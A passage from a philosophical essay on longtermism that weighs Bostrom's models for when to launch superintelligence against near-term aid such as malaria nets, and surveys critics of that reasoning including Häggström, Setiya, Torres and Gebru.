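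If utility is logarithmic, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. We can write utility as 6 + ln c, where c is income as a multiple of today's. The value of a year of life reaches ten when income is about 55 times today's (ln c = 4). At 10 per cent continuous growth this takes 40 years, and the cumulative risk by then is 33 per cent.

With more curvature, utility might be 7 − 1/c. A person with today's income still has a utility of 6 and still gains as much from a small raise, but further raises soon add very little. By the same reasoning, people should now switch the AI off after about four and a half years, when incomes are 57 per cent higher and the cumulative risk is about 4 per cent. Since utility can never exceed 7, no amount of wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of more than one in seven. Nobody has observed people 50 times as rich as modern Americans,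 so we have little evidence about which curve is right at that level.

Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. A rich person may have little use for more money, but a cure for ageing would give people more years of life, the same thing extinction would take away. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years from 40 to 80 and changed nothing else, accepting any extinction risk below 50 per cent would raise life expectancy. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy would also grow without advanced AI.

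### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom takes this reasoning furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier work argued that total utilitarians should accept enormous delays for the sake of safety. Here he asks when people alive now should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only their interests count. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because its players would otherwise be safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

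In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now, compared with never launching, raises life expectancy if the probability of failure, x, satisfies

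(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below about 97 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If even a successful launch had only a 10 per cent chance of ending ageing in time for people alive now, and otherwise left their lifespans unchanged, the average after success would be 176 years and the limit 77 per cent. If we instead discount future years, giving each year of life 3 per cent less weight than the one before, the distant centuries add almost nothing to the sum and the limit falls to 44 per cent.

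### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the obvious alternative, which is to wait until the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of failure fall by a constant proportion each year. Waiting for a year lowers the risk for everyone who survives it, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. Write m₀ for the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after success (1/1,400), and r for the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

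(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower. Applying his formula gives these delays.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 5 years |

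The percentages are relative, so a 5 per cent fall reduces a 50 per cent risk to 47.5 per cent. Delays are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly or moderately fast, because a long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls very fast and often pointless if it falls very slowly.

A short delay can be the best policy even when the launch would still be dangerous. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, the best policy is to wait nine years and then launch with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone. Life expectancy is then about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting several more decades would make the launch much safer, but too many of the people counted would die first.

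Discounting at 3 per cent a year lengthens this delay from nine years to 15, because people have less to gain from distant centuries. If life after success would also be twice as good, the delay falls to about six years. Bostrom then allows for people who value their first extra decades more than their last, as most of us do if we would refuse a coin toss between doubling our remaining years and dying immediately. This makes them somewhat more cautious. If extra years lose value to the degree he takes from health research, and lifespans are fixed at 40 and 1,400 years, the 97 per cent limit falls to about 93 per cent. Extra years lose value much more slowly here than extra income did in the growth model, where it became nearly worthless, which is one reason the acceptable risks are so high.

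How long someone should want to wait also depends on how many years they have left to live. With no discounting and a 50 per cent risk that falls by 5 per cent a year, someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom infers that giving priority to people who are worse off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

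His most practical advice comes from a model in which safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, instead of studying only its predecessors. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, slower but still fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, developers run safety tests during the pause, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

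This advice works poorly if researchers can solve the main safety problems only by working slowly on weaker systems, because hurrying through the early stage then wastes the most useful time. The advice also requires the pause to happen, since a developer who hurries and then can't pause has made the situation more dangerous. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only months apart, so a company may have little time for caution before a rival catches up. He also lists many ways a government ban could backfire, such as by pushing the work into secret military projects or by lasting so long that nobody ever gets the benefits.

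### Objections to the surgery analogy

Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy based on these models, and in a reply to a reader he denied that the simplest one makes a 97 per cent risk acceptable. That model shows only that, on its assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level. Life expectancy is one consideration among several, and the model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether each extra year matters as much as the last.

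In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom can present striking arguments for haste and then, when challenged, retreat to the claim that he was only exploring one moral view. He also criticizes Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before it is finished. These are fair complaints about presentation and priorities, but they don't show that the calculation is wrong given its assumptions.

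More fundamentally, Häggström objects that the models count years of life and their quality, but people want other things too. He suspects that the average person would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Imposing a high risk of death on people on the grounds that they misjudge their own interests would be an extreme form of paternalism. A patient agrees to surgery, whereas a developer would be imposing the risk on eight billion people without their agreement. Häggström doesn't think everyone must consent, since that would amount to a ban, but he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The analogy with surgery draws attention to the lack of consent, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult just to raise her life expectancy.

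Other critics point out that people alive now care about what happens after their deaths. They want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom considers love between the generations now living and argues that its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want haste for their grandparents' sake. This argument doesn't address the wish for humanity to outlast everyone now alive. Bostrom has replied to such critics that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

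We can add this wish to his model without counting future people's own interests. Suppose that a person values humanity's continuation as much as y extra years of her own life, and that only the launch threatens it. Compared with never launching, she should accept a risk of up to

1,360 / (1,400 + y).

If she cares about humanity as much as about her own remaining 40 years, the limit is still 94 per cent. If she cares about it as much as she would about 1,400 years of life, the limit falls to 49 per cent, and in the case with a nine-year delay she would wait about 25 years instead of nine. Ordinary concern for the future therefore doesn't overturn the result by itself, but very strong concern changes it a great deal.

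Another objection compares two cases. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. In the second, 97 per cent of people are certain to die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The simple model values both equally, although almost everyone would find the second monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the first is even worse, since the survivors in the second could rebuild. Bostrom answers that the second leaves people with very unequal lives, and that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both answers rely on considerations other than expected years of life, so they support the critic's view that the model leaves out too much to determine what risk is acceptable.

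Conventional medicine or more limited AI may also offer safer ways to slow ageing, and people could then wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, and considers a case in which the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 per cent within five years. Postponing the launch by 50 years might then make sense. His main models assume no such breakthrough, which makes an early launch look better than it would if medicine had even a fair chance of success.

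### The comparison with present people only

In the $100 million comparison, if only present people count, the nets save 20,000 lives and the programme saves 8,000. The gap is wider in years of life. If a rescued child gains 60 years and an average person would lose 40 in a sudden extinction, the nets save 1.2 million years and the programme saves 320,000. Assuming that every survivor will live for 1,400 years does not help the programme, because the rescued children would live that long too.

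Yet the programme easily passes a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans. A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death for 340 million people saves 340 expected lives. At the round figure of $10 million per life, that is worth

340 × $10 million = $3.4 billion,

or 34 times the programme's cost. At the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million for 2021, it is worth $4 billion.

These results are compatible because the test compares the value of the extra safety to Americans with the $100 million they would spend on it, while the comparison with the nets shows which use of the money saves more lives. If we also valued the lives saved by the nets at $10 million each, they would be worth $200 billion, or 2,000 times the cost of the nets. A US government that counts only benefits to its own citizens would still choose the programme, since almost none of the children are American,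 but a foundation that counts everyone alive equally would choose the nets.

The next table shows how much the result depends on what $100 million can achieve. The figures use a value of $10 million per American life and no discount for later deaths.

| Source of the assumed effect | Cut in risk | Lives saved worldwide | Value to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $100 million comparison | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $3.4 billion |
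| Shulman and Thornley's programme | 1 in 4 million (global catastrophe) | 1,250 | $470 million |
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 83 million | 96 | $41 million |

The programme is worth its cost to Americans if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 34 million. It saves more lives than the nets only if it lowers the risk by more than one in 400,000. If the reduction falls between those two figures, the American government has good reason to pay for the programme, but a foundation concerned with people alive now should buy nets.

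All these figures are calculated as if extinction would happen immediately. If the catastrophe would otherwise come in 50 years, discounting at 3 per cent reduces the $3.4 billion to about $780 million, and discounting at 7 per cent reduces it to $115 million, barely more than the cost. Many people alive now would also have died of other causes by then, so the programme would save fewer than 8,000 of them.

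It also matters whether the programme slows AI down. On the total view, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk was worth a delay of 1,000 years in settling space. If we count only people alive now, and a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all of the 170,000 deaths that happen each day, a delay of little more than an hour would lead to as many deaths as the programme prevents.

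## Whether the argument licenses neglect of people suffering now

A foundation that counts future people and accepts the estimates behind the $100 million comparison will usually fund the extinction programme. The 20,000 people whom the nets would have saved then die of malaria. Critics think a moral theory with this result is mistaken, while defenders answer that any limited budget leaves some people without help. The foundation only fails to help people, and whether the same reasoning could justify harming them is a separate question.

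### How neglect follows from the theory

Strong longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. In a 2019 draft of their case for it, Greaves and MacAskill compare two actions by adding up the difference in value between them over time:

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL.

Here t is the length of the near future, T is the length of the whole future, and ΔS and ΔL are the average differences per year before and after t. Suppose the near future is the next 100 years, and humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. The expected future is then ten million years, 100,000 times as long as the near future, so long-run effects matter more than near-term ones even if they are only slightly more than a 100,000th as large per year.

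The draft concludes that when we rank actions we can often ignore, "in the first instance", everything that happens in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and use short-run effects as little more than tie-breakers. *Against longtermism* reads this as advice to ignore short-term consequences. That reading is too strong, because a consequence can matter even if it only breaks ties. A patient who chooses a surgeon by survival rates, and compares waiting times only if the rates are equal, can still dislike waiting. But the milder reading is still troubling, because in the $100 million comparison it would make 20,000 deaths little more than a tie-breaker.

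The 2021 version is worded more cautiously and covers only the most important decisions, such as how to spend money that could go to any cause. The table shows how many lives Greaves and MacAskill expect $100 to save under three estimates of the number of future lives. They assume that nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
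|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

On the most cautious estimate, AI safety work does 4,000 times as much good as bed nets, and it is the only option still open to donors that does more good than they do. But of the options compared, its estimate has the least evidence behind it.

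Many people who give to fight malaria accept the principle behind these figures. They think a child in Malawi counts as much as a child next door. Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that a person's date of birth matters no more than her nationality. A critic who gives future people less weight has to explain why distance in time should count when distance in space doesn't.

Giving present and future people equal weight can favour postponing help even when extinction isn't at issue. Moller (2006) supposes that we can increase our wealth over time, that life-saving aid will get cheaper, and that poor countries will still contain people at risk. It then seems better to invest the money and help later. At 5 per cent a year, $5,000 grows to about $57,000 in 50 years, enough to save 11 people instead of one even if the cost per life stays the same. The same reasoning would apply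 again in 50 years. Moller aims to explain this view, not vindicate it. The assumption that aid will get cheaper is doubtful, because the cheapest ways of saving lives may be gone by then.

### From the best option to a duty

For a consequentialist who thinks we must always do the best we can, buying the nets would be wrong, not just second-best. Other moral theories don't imply this so directly. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen points out that what we ought to do doesn't follow logically from what is best, since morality may allow people to give their own interests extra weight.

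Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap by appealing to the stakes. They think we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and no serious moral constraint forbids it. In wartime, for example, people may lose their ordinary freedom to buy luxuries or live with their families. The principle leaves room for absolute exceptions, such as a permission to save one's own child or a ban on torture. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) also argue for a duty on the grounds that the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is small.

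The argument is persuasive about what donors must sacrifice, since the foundation will spend its $100 million anyway and gives up nothing by choosing the programme. But the people who go without nets lose the most. Their deaths are not a sacrifice by the donor, and Greaves and MacAskill do not count them as a breach of a constraint. Someone who thinks the foundation has a strict duty to rescue people it can easily save would reject the claim that no serious constraint forbids this choice.

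### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Critics often quote a passage from Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argues that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how our actions affect humanity's development over millions of years or more. He then considers whether the best way to influence that development is through the "ripple effects" of ordinary good works. For example, curing a child's blindness gives his parents more free time and makes him a more productive adult, which helps other people.

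Beckstead finds it plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he says, the two are about equally important. He also gives less priority than he once did to suffering on factory farms, because he expects relieving it to do little for the far future.

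Beckstead wasn't advising donors to move their money from poor countries to rich ones. His phrase "other things being equal" excludes differences in cost, which are enormous. If bed nets save a life in a poor country for $5,000 and saving a life in a rich country costs $5 million, the ripple effects of saving the second life would have to make it a thousand times as important for the money to do as much good. The thesis also sets aside justice and special obligations, and Beckstead doesn't claim great confidence in its conclusions. As a student he pledged half his after-tax income to organisations fighting poverty in developing countries.

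The context doesn't resolve the moral objection, though. Suppose a Swiss child and a Malawian child are drowning and we can save only one. If we know nothing else about them, Beckstead's reasoning favours saving the Swiss child. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill discuss the similar view that doctors shouldn't give some patients priority for being more useful to society. They answer that this view depends on special features of medicine, such as patients' trust and the message a public health service would send about its citizens' worth if it ranked them this way. But a donor who passed over the Malawian child for being less productive would send much the same message.

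A longtermist can answer better by doubting the claim about ripple effects. Higher productivity mostly speeds up development, and on the total view even a tiny increase in safety is worth much more than speed. Faster innovation can also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from changing its direction, and his remarks about productivity mainly support an effect on speed. So his premises don't establish that lives in rich countries matter more for the far future, though they do make the equal treatment of two drowning children depend on an economic forecast.

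### Adding up small chances

If the nets cover 40 million people and save 20,000 lives, each person covered gains a one in 2,000 chance of being saved. The extinction programme gives each living person a one in a million chance, which is 500 times smaller. On the total view, we multiply these chances by the number of people and compare the results. Sceptics about aggregation instead ask how strong each person's claim to help is.

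On the strictest version, only the strongest individual claim matters. On a milder version, limited aggregation, many weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. Most of us might let one person die to save a thousand from paralysis, but not to spare any number of people a headache.

Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that future people have only extremely weak claims on us to do work that benefits the far future. She applies this argument to preventing catastrophes in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). According to a summary of that paper, her argument relies on our uncertainty about whether the work will help anyone, not on counting future lives for less. In a related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she finds contractualism largely incompatible with longtermism.

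She reaches the same conclusion whether we judge claims by people's prospects or by how things turn out. If we judge by prospects, a future person in the $100 million comparison gains at most a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and it is debatable whether existing benefits her at all. If a claim must be at least a hundredth as strong as its rival to be relevant, we should choose the nets however many future people there are. If a thousandth is enough, 10¹⁴ tiny claims can be added up, and we should choose the programme. The objection therefore depends on a threshold that nobody knows how to set precisely.

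If we judge by how things turn out, some people we could have saved will almost certainly die without the nets. But there is only a one in a million chance that anyone will lose anything for lack of the programme, so we have to discount the complaints of everyone who might die in the extinction it could have prevented.

*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, proposes that contractualists measure the claims they satisfy per dollar, weighting each claim by its strength, instead of measuring expected value. By this measure, helping very poor people alive now generally comes before protecting future people, even when its expected value is lower.

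Greaves and MacAskill reply that scepticism about aggregation would excuse people from duties they really have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a person deciding whether to cut her carbon emissions, offers only a tiny expected benefit to anyone else, yet at least some such people have a duty to act. A reviewer of their paper objected that none of these people gives up an opportunity to save many identified people. The distinction is fair, but it does little to strengthen the case for bed nets, because we can't identify in advance which of the 40 million people will live because of them.

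A stronger objection, from a commenter on *If Contractualism Then AMF*, is that the case for bed nets also depends on adding up small chances. Suppose the foundation could instead spend $100 million on rescuing one trapped miner who would otherwise certainly die. His claim is 2,000 times as strong as that of anyone under a net. If a rule excludes the programme because its claims are 500 times weaker than those for the nets, it must also exclude the nets when the miner needs rescuing, and the foundation would have to save him and let 20,000 people die.

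Judging claims by how things turn out avoids this result, because many people will almost certainly die without the nets. But then only the programme's low chance of success counts against it, which returns us to the dispute about tiny probabilities. The objection is also weaker against large programmes. The American plan costing up to $400 billion would lower each citizen's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, or one in 1,800, slightly more than a net does.

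### What people are owed

Some people suffering now have a claim to help because someone wronged them. Suppose a mining company poisons a village's water, and cleaning it up and compensating the villagers would cost $60 million. The company could instead spend the money on extinction-risk work as effective as the programme. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, $60 million would save an expected 60 million lives, so by a simple calculation the company should fund that work and leave the villagers unpaid. Most of us think the company has no right to make that choice, because it owes the villagers the money.

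Special obligations raise a similar problem. Governments have duties to their citizens, and parents to their children, that they don't have to everyone. A sum of well-being includes a child's happiness but leaves out her parents' responsibility for her.

Consequentialists can reply that we are all better off if companies pay for the damage they do and parents look after their own children. This explains why the rules are useful, but it makes the villagers' claim depend on the effects of paying them. If the company could default without weakening anyone's respect for the rules, then by the consequentialist calculation it should again do so. Counting an unrepaired wrong as a bad outcome in itself does not help much either, because we would have to treat the wrong as being as bad as 60 million deaths to change the result.

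A reply that takes the objection more seriously is that debts come first and the case for extinction work applies to whatever is left. This fits the duty Greaves and MacAskill defend, which holds only when acting on it violates no serious constraint. A foundation that has wronged nobody could still choose the programme. How much is left depends on how far responsibility extends. If rich countries owe poor ones for colonialism or climate damage, much of what they call aid is money they already owe.

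Justice can also support work on extinction risk. Developers who expose everyone to a dangerous technology may wrong the people they endanger, including those not yet born, and owe them protection. The objection therefore shows that who caused a danger, and who owes what to whom, can matter as much as the number of people affected, but not that people alive now always come first.

### Four criticisms of longtermist reasoning

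The next four criticisms, which are often conflated, apply to different parts of the argument, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

In *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that effective altruists try to judge from a neutral standpoint that gives no weight to anyone's particular perspective. But in her view, we often need experience and sympathy to see what is happening to people, for example that a company's treatment of its workers is domination and not just a source of discomfort. Without this understanding, she argues, we will favour problems that are easy to measure and overlook the institutions that cause them.

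A consequentialist can accept part of Crary's criticism, since she can listen to workers and count domination as a serious harm. But she can't accept Crary's claim that some of these harms can't be placed on a common scale. If Crary is right about that, it would be a mistake to compare the nets with the programme by a single total, whatever numbers we used. We would still have to decide between them, though, and we couldn't work out from Crary's criticism how much weight to give to people who may live later.

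In *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), a review of a book by MacAskill, the philosopher Kieran Setiya objects to a premise about value. He defends the intuition that adding a happy person doesn't in itself make the world better. If he is right, the programme in the $100 million comparison saves 8,000 lives instead of 100 million, and the foundation should buy the nets.

The best reply to Setiya is that neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, or could act to give her an even better one. If having the child in either case were exactly as good as having no child, the two lives would have to be equally good, but one is better. A defender can say that having a child is neither better nor worse than not having one, nor exactly as good. But as Broome argued, this version of neutrality can make it hard to say that other harms make an outcome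 worse. Setiya's criticism may still be right, and if so it removes most of the reason for neglecting people alive now.

In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), Émile Torres is more concerned with how the theory makes us see people. If people matter as containers of well-being, creating one person can make up for the death of another. Even a disaster that kills billions can look minor next to a future of trillions of people, so long as humanity recovers. Torres cites Bostrom's description of the worst past catastrophes as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

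The point about containers is accurate for the simplest form of the total view, in which saving 20,000 people is worth the same as creating 20,000 equally good lives. A longtermist could give existing people extra weight. But with 10¹⁶ future lives, the programme would still take priority even if each counted for only a thousandth as much as a person alive now, so the extra weight would show more concern for existing people without changing the decision. Defenders can also correctly say that a loss may be immense even when it is small by comparison. This answers the charge that they think present suffering is trivial, but not the charge that they would let it continue.

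*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, is named after an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, the race harms marginalised people now, by exploiting workers and concentrating power, for the sake of a promised utopia. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that developers should build tools with a defined purpose instead.

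A sound argument can have objectionable origins, so the history doesn't show that the argument for preventing extinction is unsound. The history can still be a reason for suspicion if people accept weak estimates because those estimates make their own work seem important. The claim about testing is separate from the history, and someone who fears extinction could agree with it completely. Many such people want companies to stop building general AI, which would also end some of the harms that Gebru and Torres describe. It would take evidence to establish whether concern about extinction draws attention or money away from those harms.

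### How much the present could owe

Critics have long complained that consequentialism demands too much, because a rich person could nearly always do more good by giving away her next $100 than by spending it on herself. Counting future people strengthens this complaint. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives in expectation, while $100 spent on malaria bed nets saves a fortieth of a life.

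The argument also changes who has to make the sacrifice. The familiar demand is that the rich help the poor. But by this arithmetic, a Malawian family with $100 set aside for medical treatment could also save 100 expected lives by giving the money to AI safety. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that putting the future first may mean neglecting racial injustice or global poverty. He adds that some readers will think this is impermissible, not just more than morality can require.

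The demand could also persist at very high levels of spending. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on reducing extinction risk, another $100 million lowers the risk by one in a million, and the effect of an extra dollar halves each time total spending doubles. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, extinction work remains better than bed nets until an extra dollar does only a 5,000th as much as it does now, which would happen when spending reached $5 trillion a year, a little less than a twentieth of world output. With 10¹⁶ lives, spending would have to reach $500 trillion a year, several times world output. Most of what people in rich countries buy for themselves does much less good than nets, so spending would have to rise even further before they could keep their money.

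Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is a limit to what morality can demand, society today is nowhere near it. That is a good reason to do more now, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. They also think the personal sacrifices are comparatively small for most people in rich countries, which would excuse the Malawian family. But that excuse relies on a permission to put one's own interests first, which a strict consequentialist doesn't recognise. She would have to either argue that people who give up too much become less effective or abandon the idea that we must always do the best we can.

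*High risk, low reward* gives consequentialists another way to reduce the demand. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent every century, the programme does only two and a half times as much good as the nets, so the demand is close to the familiar one. If the danger soon passes, each dollar does much more good, but only a few generations would have to make the sacrifice.

### Making room for people alive now

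Consequentialists can make room for present harms in several ways without giving up the argument. The most straightforward is to appeal to diminishing returns. Anyone who maximises expected value should move to the next cause once the best opportunities are gone, so this reason follows from consequentialism itself. On the assumptions just used, that point comes very late, but returns can fall much faster than those assumptions imply. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, an extra dollar spent on finding asteroids now does about a 1,700th as much good as earlier dollars did. A fall three times as large would make the nets better than the programme with 10¹⁴ lives at stake.

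In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. On a more expansive form, the far future would still take priority even after society had invested heavily in it. They reach no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible. If only the minimal form is true, the world could fund the best work on preventing extinction and then justifiably turn to present suffering, such as that caused by malaria.

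Indirect effects also give the theory a principled reason to help people now. Healthy children grow up to work, invent and vote, and a less desperate world might handle dangerous technology better. To match the programme through these effects, saving 20,000 children would have to lower the risk of extinction by almost one in a million, or one in 20 billion for each child. Nobody can rule that out, but Greaves and MacAskill think it unlikely that nets are the best way to improve the far future. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the charity that does the most good this decade also did the most good over the next million years.

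Even if the coincidence were real, it would give present people insecure protection. The sick child would deserve help mainly because of what she might later contribute, and a dying patient, who will contribute very little, would deserve almost none. This reasoning led Beckstead to favour saving lives in rich countries.

Uncertainty about morality itself seems more promising. Beckstead's outline of his thesis, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, accepts that if we significantly relax his assumptions, the far future matters much less and problems such as world health become more pressing. We might therefore expect someone who doubts those assumptions to move towards the nets. But if she treats moral theories like uncertain facts, and weights the value each assigns by her confidence in it, the larger numbers decide the matter. Suppose she gives the total view a 1 per cent chance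 of being right and otherwise counts only people alive now. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the programme is then worth

8,000 + 0.01 × 100 million = 1,008,000 lives,

about 50 times as many as the nets save. The nets would come out ahead only if her confidence in the total view were below about one in 8,000.

This calculation assumes that both theories measure value on the same scale, and it isn't clear that they do. We could instead scale them so that the difference between the nets and the programme is equally important on each. She would then follow the theory she thinks more likely and buy the nets. Taking moral uncertainty into account is therefore also a principled way to make room for present people, but whether it favours the nets or the programme depends on a choice of scale that neither theory can settle.

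In 2009 Bostrom proposed another method, which is to imagine a parliament where each moral theory has seats in proportion to our confidence in it. The representatives would bargain and might agree to divide the budget. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, has defended such a division, which it calls "worldview diversification". It treats concern for the long-term future, for people alive now and for animals as separate outlooks, each with some claim on its money.

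If the foundation split its $100 million equally, it would save 10,000 people with nets and lower the risk of extinction by one in two million. This would not maximise expected value on either the total view or a view that counts only people alive now. On the total view, with 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the split gives up 50 million expected lives to save 10,000. If only people alive now count, it saves 14,000 of them in expectation, instead of the 20,000 that nets alone would save.

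Whether the split is principled depends on the reason for it. A foundation has a principled reason if it is unsure which outlook is right and thinks each deserves a fair share of influence, though it is then no longer maximising a single total. A foundation that is sure of the total view, but pays for bed nets to keep its staff, its allies or its good name, has made a practical compromise. The money saves the same number of people either way, but the second foundation's commitment to them would end as soon as the compromise stopped being useful.

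## Whether the stakes could justify harming people now, and who decides

A foundation that funds the extinction programme fails to save 20,000 people. Suppose instead that the programme costs nothing but requires a secret vaccine trial that will kill 20,000 people who never agreed to take part. With 10¹⁴ good lives at stake, the trade-off is still 100 million expected lives against 20,000. Many people who would forgive the foundation would want the trial's organisers imprisoned. A consequentialist who judges each act only by its results would consider the two choices equally good, unless killing people has further effects that failing to save them does not.

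### A country for a one-in-a-million chance

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Olle Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who he is or where in the country he is, but the president could remove the danger by killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

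About 83 million people live there. If only people alive now count, the attack saves 8,000 expected lives, far fewer than it kills, so the calculation weighs heavily against it. The expected lives saved equal the lives lost if survival would secure 83 trillion lives, slightly below Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, the attack saves ten billion expected lives, about 120 times as many as it kills. That is more than the population of the world, so the same calculation would justify the president in killing nearly everyone on Earth, provided enough people survived to rebuild.

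Häggström suggests that destroying Germany would raise the risk of extinction from nuclear war by more than one in a million. This is plausible, since Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000, and increasing that figure by a thousandth of itself would cancel the benefit. But Häggström doubts that world leaders would understand this, and he ultimately concludes that there are some things we must not do, whatever the result of the calculation.

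Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of Häggström's book, argues that he should have rejected the calculation itself, because anyone can invent more lunatics. Bergström (2016), a more sympathetic reviewer, also finds him torn, since he seems to accept that preventing extinction deserves nearly all our resources but resists the conclusion. Häggström's position is still coherent, just as a health service can use expected value to choose between drugs and still refuse to kill a patient for her organs.

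In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield replies that critics have always accused consequentialists of justifying murder, and that longtermists needn't be consequentialists. He also points out that longtermists care a great deal about peace and disarmament. The objection is old, but astronomical stakes make it more serious. The usual examples involve killing one person to save five who would certainly die, but with stakes this large, a very weak suspicion that killing millions would prevent extinction is enough to justify it.

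### Watching everyone

Some writers on extinction have seriously discussed coercive measures. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that we were lucky that nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, because if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, somebody would have. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and making states cooperate.

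One possible safeguard is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials would monitor the recordings and could send police or drones to stop a suspect. According to Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), the policy recommendations in Bostrom's paper include real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology.

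Bostrom presents the danger as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to weigh against others, and warns that despots could use the same powers to protect themselves from rebellion. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that we should build this system now. Cremer and Kemp answer that his argument is more than a harmless thought experiment, because he published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk and a popular article. The argument is still conditional, but its publicity is a good reason to ask how an aspiring autocrat might use it.

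Belfield objects that Bostrom worries about the wrong people. States and large companies have created most of the danger so far, and he expects them to create most of the danger from AI and new biotechnology too, so watching everyone else would do little good. Cremer and Kemp add that governments and technology firms would control the surveillance. These objections would be weaker if one person with cheap equipment could make a deadly virus.

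A longtermist can also oppose the surveillance system on longtermist grounds, because permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe. Suppose tyranny would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value, and surveillance would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Surveillance would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

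### Enforcing a ban by force

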